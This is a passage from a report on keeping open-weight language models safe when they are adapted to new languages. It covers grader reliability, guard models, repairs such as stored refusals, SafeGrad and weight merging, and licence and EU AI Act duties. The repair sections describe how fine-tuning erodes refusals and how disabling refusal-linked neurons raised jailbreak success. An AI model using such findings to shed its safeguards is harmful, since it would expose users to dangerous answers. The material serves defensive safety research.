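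In Swahili the guard probably made the opposite mistake and passed harmful answers. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 9.3 points after training, yet the share of answers flagged hardly changed. Before relying on the guard, the team had labelled 30 answers per language and required it to match at least 80 percent of their labels. It failed only in Swahili, where the team had to label English translations because none of them read the language. When they translated into English the Swahili answers that the guard had passed, and had them judged again, the total flagged share was 17.9 percent before training and 25 to 29 percent after. Nobody checked those translations, but the results make the near-zero change in the table hard to trust.

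Testing the model on its intended task would not have revealed the problem either. In a separate experiment, the team trained the model to summarise news. Its summaries became much closer to human-written ones, partly because they were shorter, but the share of flagged Korean answers to harmful prompts still rose by 4.5 points.

Human readers can disagree too. When the team repeated the main experiment with IBM's Granite 4.1, the guard measured a rise in unsafe answers from 19.2 to 40.3 percent in Korean, but only two of the four human readers found a clear rise. On the 100 answers that all four had read, one reader marked 57 as unsafe and the others marked between 20 and 29. A project should have at least two readers, who should agree on written rules for what counts as harmful before they start reading.

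The costs were low. The team spent about 40 dollars on cloud computing for the whole study, in addition to work on the laptop. One reader judged 640 answers in at most 101 minutes, or less than ten seconds each, which is fast for deciding whether instructions are dangerous. At a minute per answer and the 18 dollars an hour that Tasawong and colleagues paid, 600 answers would cost 180 dollars per reader.

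### Choosing a grader

Automatic graders can work well outside English. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), two people checked GPT-5.2's verdicts on 300 sampled answers in ten languages. One agreed with 93 percent of the verdicts and the other with 97 percent. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested three models as judges of whether an answer complied or refused. Their agreement with people was above 85 percent in most languages but notably lower in Igbo, so an average over ten languages can hide one in which the grader fails.

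Published reliability figures for LLM judges often don't show how well the judge works in a particular language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes one study that took its figure from an English benchmark and another that reported a correlation of 0.948 with expert grades across two languages combined. Similar totals also don't establish that a judge agrees with people on individual answers. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people rated 136 of 300 answers as unsafe and GPT-4o rated 150 as unsafe, but errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

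Guard models are free to download and easier to run than the largest chat models, but a long list of supported languages is weak evidence of quality. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes a guard that covers 17 languages and a training set of 1.91 million examples, while Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that multilingual data for such guards relies substantially on machine-translated English examples. In *Lost in Refusal*, a version of PolyGuard agreed with the research team's labels on only 18 of 30 Korean answers and 11 of 30 English ones.

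Guard models often miss harmful content. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that on RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity test, Meta's Llama Guard 3 was right 95 percent of the time when it flagged a prompt, but it found only 29 percent of the harmful prompts. A project that used it as its only grader could wrongly treat unflagged content as safe.

The most useful precaution, which the Purdue team took, is to label some answers by hand and compare those labels with the grader's verdicts. Thirty labels per language are enough to identify a very poor grader but not to confirm a good one, because agreement on 24 of 30 answers is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 63 to 90 percent.

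Asking the model grader a narrow question also helps. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model judges agreed fairly well on whether an answer about violence was a refusal, but much less on whether it was safe or culturally sensitive. The grader can count refusals, which leaves native speakers more time to judge safety and cultural sensitivity.

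The grader also needs a third label for answers that make no sense, like the deflections in *TukaBench*. In the distillation study, GPT-4o marked 94 of 311 Swahili answers from a Llama 3 chat model as invalid, but none of its English answers.

### Adding refusals to the training data

The simplest repair is to include refusals in the training data. The Purdue team gave the original model harmful prompts kept separate from the test set, and saved 47 of its refusals (18 in English, 13 in Korean and 16 in Chinese). They added either one or five copies of these refusals to the 1,800 harmless examples.

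They compared this with SafeGrad, which uses the same refusals differently. At each training step it works out how the new examples would change the weights, and removes the part of that change that would weaken the stored refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* gives the arithmetic for a similar method, A-GEM. Let g be the gradient for the new examples and r the gradient for the stored refusals. A gradient is a list of numbers that tells the training program how to adjust each weight. If g · r is negative, the two conflict, and the program replaces g with

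g − (g · r / r · r) r.

The result no longer conflicts with the refusals, at least for a small step. The table compares the repairs, with all figures given as percentages averaged over two training runs.

| Training | Flagged answers to harmful prompts, Korean | Harmless prompts refused, English | Harmless prompts refused, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| Harmless examples only | 17.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
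| With SafeGrad | 8.9 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| With 47 refusals, one copy | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.4 |
| With 47 refusals, five copies | 6.2 | 15.0 | 10.6 |

Five copies brought the Korean figure almost back to its starting point, but the model then refused 15 percent of harmless English prompts. SafeGrad removed most of the increase without noticeably increasing such refusals. A health service might prefer SafeGrad because refusing a frightened patient's question can do harm, while the operator of a general chatbot for teenagers might accept more refusals. The evidence for both repairs is provisional because the stored refusals came from the same benchmark as the test and nobody read the repaired models' answers.

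Replaying the model's earlier behaviour can work better than replaying the text of its refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* tested a method called DER, which also stores the scores that the original model gave to every possible next token. During training it adds the penalty

λ ‖f(x) − z‖²,

where z is the list of stored scores for a harmful prompt x, f(x) is the list from the model in training and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The model is thus penalised for drifting away from its old response even if it would still choose the same words. DER preserved safety best among the methods tested on three model families, but none of the new tasks involved learning a language.

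All these methods need good refusals to preserve, and even Granite produced only seven usable ones in Korean. If a model has too few, someone has to write more or use another model's answers. But the distillation study found that training models on another model's answers, as a defence against multilingual jailbreaks, made them less safe.

### Local data and filtered data

Safety examples written by local people can teach a model about slurs, scams and rumours that translated data leaves out. The best evidence for their value comes from a classifier rather than a chat model. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, describe a guard that Singapore's government technology agency built for local speech, including Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and other languages. They measured it with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and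 recall (the share of harmful texts found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Training the guard on comments from Singaporean forums gave an average F1 of 80.3 percent, compared with 45.3 percent for public English datasets. Adding the English data to the forum comments raised the score only to 81.5 percent. Tan and colleagues also used a language model to translate the local comments into Malay and Tamil, but this made the guard worse. They suspect that the translations lost some of the toxicity. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) describes keeping people involved in the translation so that culturally specific harmful expressions survive.

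Automatic localisation has helped less. In *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote English safety examples for other cultures, changing names, festivals and insults, before machine translation into eight languages. The resulting guard's average F1 was 82.8, compared with 81.7 for translation alone. Most of the tests were translations, which would hide some of the benefit. But the method also starts from English examples and a fixed list of harms, so it can't reveal harms that the list omits.

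A project can also remove training examples that are likely to damage refusals, even if they look harmless. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, compare the model's internal representation of each example with its average representations of safe and unsafe ones. For a given layer of the model, the risk score is

s(x) = cos(r(x), u) − cos(r(x), v),

where r(x) represents the example, u is the unsafe average, v is the safe average and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The method combines scores from a layer that matters in all languages with scores from layers that matter most in the example's own language. Training then uses only the fifth of the data with the lowest scores.

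On average, this produced about 60 percent fewer harmful answers than training on a random fifth of the data. The reduction varied widely by dataset, averaging about 82 percent for a large synthetic dataset but only about 39 percent for the volunteer-written Aya collection. Small projects also have too few examples to discard four-fifths of them, which would leave only 94 of Aya's 472 Burmese instructions.

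### Merging and targeted changes to the weights

Model merging can restore some safety after training. Zamir and colleagues merged two Chichewa models with Google's chat model. The larger one, with 12 billion parameters, rose from 60.6 to 86.5 on ToxiGen, a toxicity test, where the Google model scored 86.2. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it rose from 54.4 to 70.6, compared with 67.4 for the Google model. The smaller Chichewa model recovered most of its lost toxicity scores but only about half of its loss on BBQ.

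These tests were all in English, so a project would still have to test refusals in Chichewa. It could merge the models in several proportions and test each merged model with the same harmful Chichewa prompts. A merged model slightly less accurate than the one Zamir and colleagues chose might refuse much more reliably.

More precise methods change only the parts of a model that produce refusals. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons (individual units in the network) that matter when a model refuses harmful requests but not when it answers ordinary ones. They then traced which of these neurons influence each other from one layer to the next. Disabling these pathways in Qwen3 8B raised the success rate of harmful MultiJail prompts from 44 to 77 percent, while disabling the same number of random connections hardly changed it.

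The repair trains these pathways, which make up less than 1 percent of the model's parameters, using English as the reference language. For Gemma 2 9B, the share of harmful answers on MultiJail fell from 12.3 to 2.3 percent on average over five languages, and from 14.6 to 2.9 percent in Swahili. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety data reduced the average only to 11.2 percent. These results come from the original developers' chat models, and nobody has shown that the pathways remain intact after further training on, for example, a billion tokens of Khmer.

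### Guard models around the chatbot

A guard model can screen both users' messages and a chatbot's answers without changing the chatbot's weights. AI Singapore's SEA-Guard is one example for Southeast Asia, but it does not cover Khmer or Lao.

In *SEALGuard*, Shan and Yang (2025), with colleagues at Monash University, used LoRA to turn SeaLLM, a regional chat model, into a guard that detects harmful prompts in English and nine languages used in Southeast Asia. They trained it on 14,800 prompts using two consumer graphics cards. In their test, the guard caught 97 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 49 percent for Llama Guard 3.

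The comparison with Llama Guard makes SEALGuard look better than it is. Llama Guard caught only 59 percent of ordinary harmful prompts in English and 50 percent in the other languages, so language explains a small part of the gap between the two guards. SEALGuard was also trained on prompts from the same sources as the test. Every harmless prompt came from Alpaca and every ordinary harmful one from BeaverTails, so SEALGuard may have learned partly to tell the two datasets apart. Google Translate produced all the non-English prompts. A Khmer project could reasonably start with SEALGuard but should test it on prompts written by Khmer speakers.

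LionGuard 2 is much smaller. OpenAI's embedding model first converts each text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a classifier with 0.85 million parameters then uses them to label the text safe or unsafe. Tan and colleagues trained the classifier on about 26,000 texts, and retraining takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. In their tests on local text, LionGuard 2 outperformed several commercial filters in Singlish, Chinese and Malay. It was weaker in Tamil, with an F1 of 66.6 on one benchmark, compared with 88.1 for Singlish.

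The drawback is that it depends on OpenAI. Every message has to go to OpenAI's service, which is awkward for a ministry that chose an open-weight model to keep citizens' questions on its own computers. A change to the embedding model could also require retraining. When Tan and colleagues tried BGE-M3, an open embedding model, the Singlish score fell from 88.1 to 51.9.

CultureGuard is a larger, more conventional guard, which NVIDIA made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 387,000 examples in nine languages. It averaged an F1 of 84.2 over several tests, compared with 83.1 for PolyGuard and 63.9 for Llama Guard 3. Joshi and colleagues found that training on four languages instead of two improved results considerably across 17 test languages, but adding more helped little. They conclude that the guard effectively supports more than 20 languages. However, the extra languages they tested include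 Italian, Korean and Finnish, which all have plenty of digital text, so the results are weak evidence that the guard would work in Chichewa or Lao.

### Translating before classifying

If no guard model supports the language, a service can translate each message into English and classify the translation. *X-Guard* (2025) describes a system with separate components for identifying the language, translating and classifying. Researchers disagree about how well this approach works.

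*Translate, then Detect* (2025) provides the best case for translating text before classifying it. In 13 of 16 languages, this worked better than using a classifier trained on data unlike the text it had to classify. For low-resource languages, ordinary classifiers usually did better on the translated text than large language models did. The gains were greatest for languages with more resources and better translation systems, so the method helps least in low-resource languages, where projects have the fewest alternatives.

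*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation systems can introduce, amplify or obscure toxicity. Some language models refuse to translate harmful text, which would leave a filter with nothing to classify. Joshi and colleagues used Google Translate partly to avoid such refusals.

These findings are compatible because translation can work better than a classifier that was never suited to the language, but worse than one trained on good local data. A project without such data could run a multilingual guard on the original message and an English one on the translation, and block the message if either flags it. This would catch more harm but also block more harmless messages, so the project would need to rerun its harmless prompts to measure how many are blocked. For a language such as Inuktitut, where Zamir and colleagues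 already translate every question into English for the chatbot, an English guard can use the same translation.

### What community projects can use

Adding a few dozen refusals is the easiest repair for a community project, because it fits into training the project is already doing. Merging takes little computing power if the original developer has published compatible raw and chat checkpoints. Both methods still need someone who can test the result in the language. Writing local safety data doesn't require much specialist knowledge, but it takes more time from native speakers, some of whom will have to read and write disturbing material.

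Filtering with internal representations and training selected pathways are much harder, and few volunteer groups have people who can do either. Li and colleagues used 36,000 harmful queries in 18 languages to find the relevant layers, and for other languages their method has to rely on the shared layer alone. Miao and colleagues used 802 jailbreak prompts with refusals and 1,000 ordinary examples for each language, as well as tools for analysing individual neurons. Most groups also lack the resources to build a guard like CultureGuard, though using the finished guard is far easier. NVIDIA trained CultureGuard on eight data-centre chips and used several large models to prepare and label the data.

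A guard model protects people only if whoever runs the main model switches it on. A company that offers a chatbot from its own servers can pass every message through a guard that users can't remove, but a project that publishes weights can only offer the guard as a second download. Running an 8-billion-parameter guard alongside a 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model roughly triples the memory needed and slows down every answer. Someone who wants harmful instructions will leave the guard out, and a small clinic may do the same because its computer can't run both.

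Refusals that the project trains or merges into the model reach everyone who downloads it. A determined user can still remove them by fine-tuning, but a clinic that installs only the chatbot keeps them. A project that publishes weights should therefore repair the model first, and recommend a guard as extra protection for services that can run one.

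## What the original model's licence and documentation require

Meta's Llama licence, Google's older Gemma terms, Apache 2.0 and MIT do not require developers who adapt a model to test its safety. A developer can release a Basque or Khmer version without testing whether it refuses harmful requests and still comply with the original model's licence. The Llama and Gemma terms forbid harmful uses and require developers to pass those bans on. Apache 2.0 and MIT, the standard software licences that developers now use for many open-weight models, do not forbid any uses.

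### What adapters must do under each licence

Latam-GPT, the newer Latxa models and several SEA-LION models build on Llama 3.1. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the model's page on Hugging Face, contains the full licence. Anyone who distributes a derivative, or offers a service that contains one, must supply a copy of the licence and prominently display the words "Built with Llama". The derivative's name must begin with "Llama", and copies of the model must come with a short copyright notice in a text file. CENIA followed the naming rule with Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0. HiTZ's Latxa-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-v2 also identifies its base but puts "Latxa" first, which the rule as written doesn't allow.

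The licence also binds adapters to Meta's acceptable use policy, which forbids them to use the model, or allow others to use it, for purposes such as violence, fraud or unlicensed medical practice. The policy also forbids adapters to hide "any known dangers of your AI system" from users, which comes close to a safety duty. An adapter that tests its model in Basque and finds that it answers many harmful requests would have to tell its users, but one that never tests would have no known dangers to disclose.

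Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* apply to versions before Gemma 4, including the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models that some SEA-LION versions and Microsoft's Chichewa models are built on. Developers who adapt these models must include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own terms, tell later users about the restrictions, supply a copy of Google's terms and mark the files they changed. Google counts providing a hosted chatbot as distribution, so most of these duties also apply to a deployer that never shares the weights.

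Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters" and to intentionally make a derivative break the policy. This covers someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals, but not someone who accidentally weakens them by training an adapter on harmless Portuguese examples. Read literally, the policy would also forbid red-teaming, though Google almost certainly doesn't intend that.

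Both companies have since released models on simpler terms. Google switched to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4, according to MindStudio, an AI software vendor. Meta kept its own licence for Llama 4 but chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released in August 2026. Under Apache 2.0, an adapter must include the licence text, state that it changed the files and keep any notice file that came with the original. Google's separate *Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines* ask adapters to keep "gemma" out of the model's name and credit Gemma in the repository path or description, almost the reverse of Meta's rule.

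Many of Alibaba's Qwen models also use Apache 2.0, but anyone adapting one needs to check the licence for that size. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) lists Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters under Apache 2.0 and the 3-billion version under a non-commercial research licence. A small project might well choose the 3-billion version because it costs less to train, but businesses could not use the result.

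| Duty of the adapter | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 and 3 | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the licence text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass on bans on harmful uses | Yes, with the licence | Yes, as an enforceable term | No bans to pass on | No bans to pass on |
| Name the base | On a website or in documentation, and in the model's name | In a notice file | Only by keeping existing notices | Only by keeping the copyright notice |
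| Mark changed files | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test for safety | No | No | No | No |

One derivative can fall under two sets of terms. Google's definition of a derivative includes a model trained on Gemma's output to perform like Gemma. AI Singapore used text generated by Gemma 2 to train SEA-LION version 3, so the Llama-based models in that version may come under Google's terms as well as Meta's.

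A licence can also restrict use by location. Meta says in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it restricts the rights of companies and individuals based in the EU to use its multimodal Llama models, which include Llama 4. HiTZ, in the Basque Country, may therefore be unable to build its next model on Llama 4. Conditions like these also affect whether a licence counts as open source under EU law.

### What "supported" means for a language

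Meta lists eight supported languages for Llama 3.1: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The model card reports general knowledge test scores for the seven besides English, and the 8-billion-parameter model's scores range from 50 percent in Thai to 62 percent in Spanish. Meta implies that Llama 3.1 meets its "performance thresholds for safety and helpfulness" in all eight languages, but the card doesn't include the thresholds or a safety score for any language.

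Use in unsupported languages is out of scope, except that developers may fine-tune the model for more languages if they follow the licence and the use policy. They are then responsible for ensuring that its use in those languages is "safe and responsible". Meta also strongly discourages developers from offering conversation in an unsupported language without fine-tuning and safeguards of their own.

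This wording establishes who is responsible when a team adapts Llama 3.1 to Macedonian, but it doesn't specify which harms to test for, how many prompts to use, whether a native speaker must read the answers or how many harmful answers are too many. A team that tried only ten prompts could claim to have met the requirement. It is also unclear whether the requirement is binding. It appears in the model card, whereas the licence obliges adapters to follow the law and the use policy, which doesn't mention languages.

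The licence is clearer about financial risk. Meta supplies the model without warranty, and anyone who adapts it agrees to cover third-party claims against Meta over their use or distribution of it. In principle, a volunteer group could owe Meta money because its version gave a harmful answer in a language that Meta never tested.

The list can also give false reassurance. Latam-GPT's main languages, Spanish and Portuguese, are both on it, so the clause about additional languages doesn't apply. But because CENIA started from the raw checkpoint, Meta's support for Spanish is little evidence of how Latam-GPT handles harmful requests in Spanish.

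Meta has good reasons to leave testing to adapters. It cannot see what people ask a model they have downloaded, and a Macedonian team can better judge Macedonian answers. Meta also recommends free safeguards, including Llama Guard 3. But Llama Guard 3 missed many harmful answers in Southeast Asian languages, so an adapter who followed the advice could still have a poorly protected model. A short test procedure with a minimum number of prompts would take Meta little effort and would give adapters a clear standard to meet.

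For Llama 4, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists twelve languages, adding Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese. The clause that makes developers responsible for other languages is nearly unchanged, according to the text quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms.

Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* is more direct about testing but gives less information about languages. It says developers "should perform their own safety testing and tuning" for their applications and "proposed languages". Meta trained the model on more than 100 languages but says it hasn't evaluated all of them. The card mentions a "strongly supported set" without listing it, so someone adapting the model to Swahili can't tell whether Meta tested that language.

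### Who can enforce the terms

Meta and Google can each end the licence of a developer that adapts their model and breaks their terms, and the developer must then delete the model. Disputes go to courts in California. Neither licence gives users of the adapted model any such power, so a Basque speaker who receives dangerous advice from it would have to rely on ordinary law.

Licence breaches are hard to find. Meta provides an email address for reporting them and depends largely on other people to notice them. Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it has no obvious way to restrict the use of weights stored on a ministry's own computers. Neither company has much commercial reason to act against a small project that brings its model to new users.

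Courts have enforced conditions in ordinary software licences. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Milan court's ruling that a breach of one open-source licence cancelled it retroactively. A judge can easily check whether a copyright notice is missing, but would find it much harder to decide whether an adapter had made a model "safe and responsible" in Khmer, since Meta never defined the phrase.

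### How terms disappear between derivatives

Many adapters build on other people's derivatives, so the original terms have to be passed on through several releases. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In about 15 percent of 320,065 cases where one model descended from another, the two had different licence labels. Models under Google's Gemma terms most often acquired an Apache 2.0 or MIT label, neither of which includes Google's use restrictions.

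A changed label can mislead the next adapter, who is likely to read it first. It doesn't prove a breach, because whoever changed it may have included the original terms in another file. Models often have no licence label. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports about 189,000 models without licence information and 128,000 with it.

More terms seem to be lost when developers put a model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues found that developers replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5 percent of links between a model and an application. *Don't Trust the Label* traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found that developers kept licences written for AI models, such as Llama's, in only 4.2 percent of the steps from model to application.

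These figures probably overstate the number of breaches. Developers usually choose an application's licence to cover their own code, and the application may download the model separately under its original terms. Still, someone who sees only an MIT label on a chatbot's code has no reason to suspect that the model's licence bans certain uses.

Developers often fail to meet even the few requirements of permissive licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8 percent lacked the full licence text. Large organisations did no better. Developers who adapt these models therefore often don't receive the notices they would need to pass on.

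Losing documentation may matter more for safety than losing licence terms. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 percent of derivatives had cards with wording typical of automatic generation. Meta's warning about unsupported languages is in the model card, but developers who adapt the model have to pass on only the licence. They can therefore comply with the licence and still leave users of a Basque or Macedonian model unaware that Meta never vouched for its safety in their language.

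### Models released without naming their base

Sometimes users don't learn which model a derivative came from. On 2 September 2026 HUMAIN, a company set up by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), a Chinese article on national models built on Chinese ones, reports that commenters noticed the model had the same number of parameters as MiniMax M3, a Chinese open-weight model, and nearly the same name. The person who announced it then acknowledged that HUMAIN had built it on MiniMax M3.

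Rakuten (2026) announced Rakuten AI 3.0 in March as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. A government programme paid part of the training cost. The press release credits "the best from the open source community" but doesn't name a base model. Developers then found the label "deepseek_v3" in the model's configuration file, and Coinlive reports that the model's size and context length also match those of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model.

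KOCPC's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) calls Rakuten AI 3.0 a rebrand of DeepSeek V3, a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The label identifies a model's design, and Rakuten would have needed the same label if it had trained new weights with that design. It is much more likely that Rakuten further trained DeepSeek's weights, given the cost of training a 671-billion-parameter model from scratch. Comparing the two models' weights could settle the question.

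Rakuten was more open about the origin of its earlier 7-billion-parameter model. The model card, which NVIDIA hosts, lists the French model Mistral 7B as the starting point. Other Japanese developers include the base model's name in the name of their own model, as with Llama-3.3-Swallow and ABEJA-Qwen2.5, both included in a comparison in TelecomTV's *Rakuten unveils Japan’s largest high-performance AI model*.

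A press release that omits the base model doesn't necessarily break that model's licence. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) describes a March 2025 update of V3. If Rakuten started from that version, it had to keep DeepSeek's copyright notice and licence text with the weights, but it could leave DeepSeek out of its publicity. If the base had been Llama, Meta's terms would have required the new model's name to begin with "Llama".

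Outsiders could trace both models because the evidence was in public files and specifications. Those files don't show whether anyone tested refusals in Arabic or Japanese. A deployer who doesn't know the base model's name also can't look up its known weaknesses or check whether the derivative kept its refusals on political topics.

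## When the EU AI Act applies to an adapted model and to services built on it

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI model or service on the European Union's market, even if they are based in Singapore or Chile, whereas a licence binds only those who accept it. The Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, which are products built on models, such as chatbots. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS notes that a model and the system built on it can have different providers, each with its own duties.

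Very few people who adapt a model to a new language count as its provider, and hardly any of those providers have to test it for safety. The rules for AI systems affect many more organisations, but most of the strict rules don't apply until December 2027.

### Whether the model is general-purpose

The model rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Act's definition has no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. The Commission, the EU's executive, approved the guidelines in July 2025 and adopted the final version, C(2025) 7719, that November. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computation) and it can generate text or speech, or generate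 images or video from text.

BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary on an Italian academic law site, gives the Commission's formula for estimating the compute C of an ordinary language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figures for Llama 3.1 8B, took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and is well over the line. So is OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B, at about 5.4 × 10^23. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens would fall just short, at 9.6 × 10^22.

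The compute threshold is only a guide. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it, while an unusually capable model can be general-purpose even if it falls below the threshold. The Commission changed the threshold after a public consultation because several of the smaller models it had used as examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which it thought the Act shouldn't cover. But it didn't exempt larger models from such organisations, and most of the base models that language projects use today are above the threshold.

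### Ministries, universities and volunteers

The duties begin when someone places the model on the EU market. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current definition as supplying the model for the first time in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays for it. Uploading the weights to a public site such as Hugging Face can be enough. The developer, not the site, is then the provider.

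A free model can therefore be a commercial one, and the Act doesn't define exactly where commercial activity ends. The Commission refers to its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product law, for the meaning of "placing on the market". Under the Blue Guide, an activity is commercial if it takes place in a business-related context. Non-profit organisations can meet that test, depending on how regularly they supply the product and what they intend, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't.

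A ministry has no automatic exemption, because the definition of a provider includes public authorities. Publishing a Maltese model so that local companies can build products on it is probably a commercial activity, while using the model only to translate internal memos probably isn't. Using it to sort benefit claims is harder to classify. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if someone uses it in internal processes that affect people's rights, but deciding on benefits is not obviously a commercial activity.

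The Act doesn't apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a model's release. Both exclusions cover a university linguistics department that trains a Basque model to study forgetting. If the department then publishes the model under Apache 2.0 and invites businesses to use it, research is no longer the sole purpose. When several universities work as a consortium, the coordinator usually counts as the provider, so it helps to agree early on who will have that role.

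A volunteer who fine-tunes a model and uploads it once is probably outside the Act. It is less clear whether the Act covers a volunteer group that publishes regular versions, has a corporate sponsor and sells access to a hosted copy.

The original developer can also keep a model off the EU market by clearly excluding its distribution and use there. If a company still builds the model into a product for EU customers, it becomes the provider of both the model and the product. A small firm could therefore become responsible for documenting a model whose training it knows little about.

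### When an adapter becomes a provider

The Commission uses the term "downstream modifier" for a company or person that adapts a model independently of its original developer. The Act doesn't specify when a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the changed model. In the Commission's view, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risks of the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

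When an adapter retrains every weight, the number of parameters is the same before and after, so it drops out of the comparison:

(6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_new / D_original.

The test is then whether the new training used more than a third as many tokens as the original. AI Singapore continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on 200 billion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.3 percent of the original 7.2 × 10^23. To reach a third, it would have needed 5 trillion tokens. Low-resource languages have at most about 2 billion words of web text, so even if each word were split into several tokens, a project would have to train on all of it hundreds of times to reach that amount.

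If the original model's developer hasn't disclosed how much compute was used to train it, and the adapter can't estimate the amount, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Because this fallback is a fixed amount, the size of the model matters again. The table shows how the two tests would classify the same adaptation, assuming the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

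| Model size | New tokens | Compute for the adaptation, FLOP | Share of original compute | Over a third of the original? | Over the fallback threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 200 billion | 9.6 × 10^21 | 1.3% | No | No |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^22 | 6.7% | No | Yes |
| 8 billion | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 33.3% | At the line | Yes |
| 70 billion | 200 billion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 1.3% | No | Yes |
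| 70 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.0% | No | Yes |

The last row matches Latam-GPT. CENIA can estimate the compute used to train Llama 3.1 70B, and its own project used about 2 percent of that, far below the threshold for becoming a provider. If Meta had kept the size of the training data secret, the fallback threshold would have applied, and the same project would have made CENIA a provider in any EU release. Training a 70-billion-parameter model reaches the fallback threshold at about 80 billion tokens. This problem is most likely when an adapter builds on a model whose developer did not name its base, so one developer's secrecy can create duties for another. Small projects stay below the threshold whether or not the original model's compute is known. For example, training a 4-billion-parameter model on one pass over the 433 million tokens of the Chichewa corpus takes about 10^19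 FLOP, some 3,000 times less than the fallback threshold.

The Commission has sensible reasons for using compute. Developers can calculate it easily, and a modification that uses that much compute has probably also used a lot of new data, which is relevant to the copyright duties. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model, and it didn't want to treat people differently based on the size of the model they chose. It also admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking.

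But compute doesn't measure how much a change affects a model's behaviour. Merging two models takes almost no compute, and training on as few as 1,000 harmless examples quadrupled one Gemma model's compliance with harmful requests in Portuguese. A threshold based on behaviour could catch such cases. Whatever the threshold, though, a small derivative that lost all its refusals and kept its other abilities would be unlikely to meet the underlying test. Refusals are not among the properties that the Commission lists, and the Act limits systemic risk to models as capable as the most advanced ones.

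Learning a language, however, could well count as a significant change in capabilities. AI Singapore's training, for example, improved one NVIDIA model's understanding of Tamil from poor to good. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a court could decide that a developer who adapts a model this way is a provider even at far below the one-third compute threshold. This risk is small for now because the European Commission, which enforces these rules, says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and ties these to the one-third threshold.

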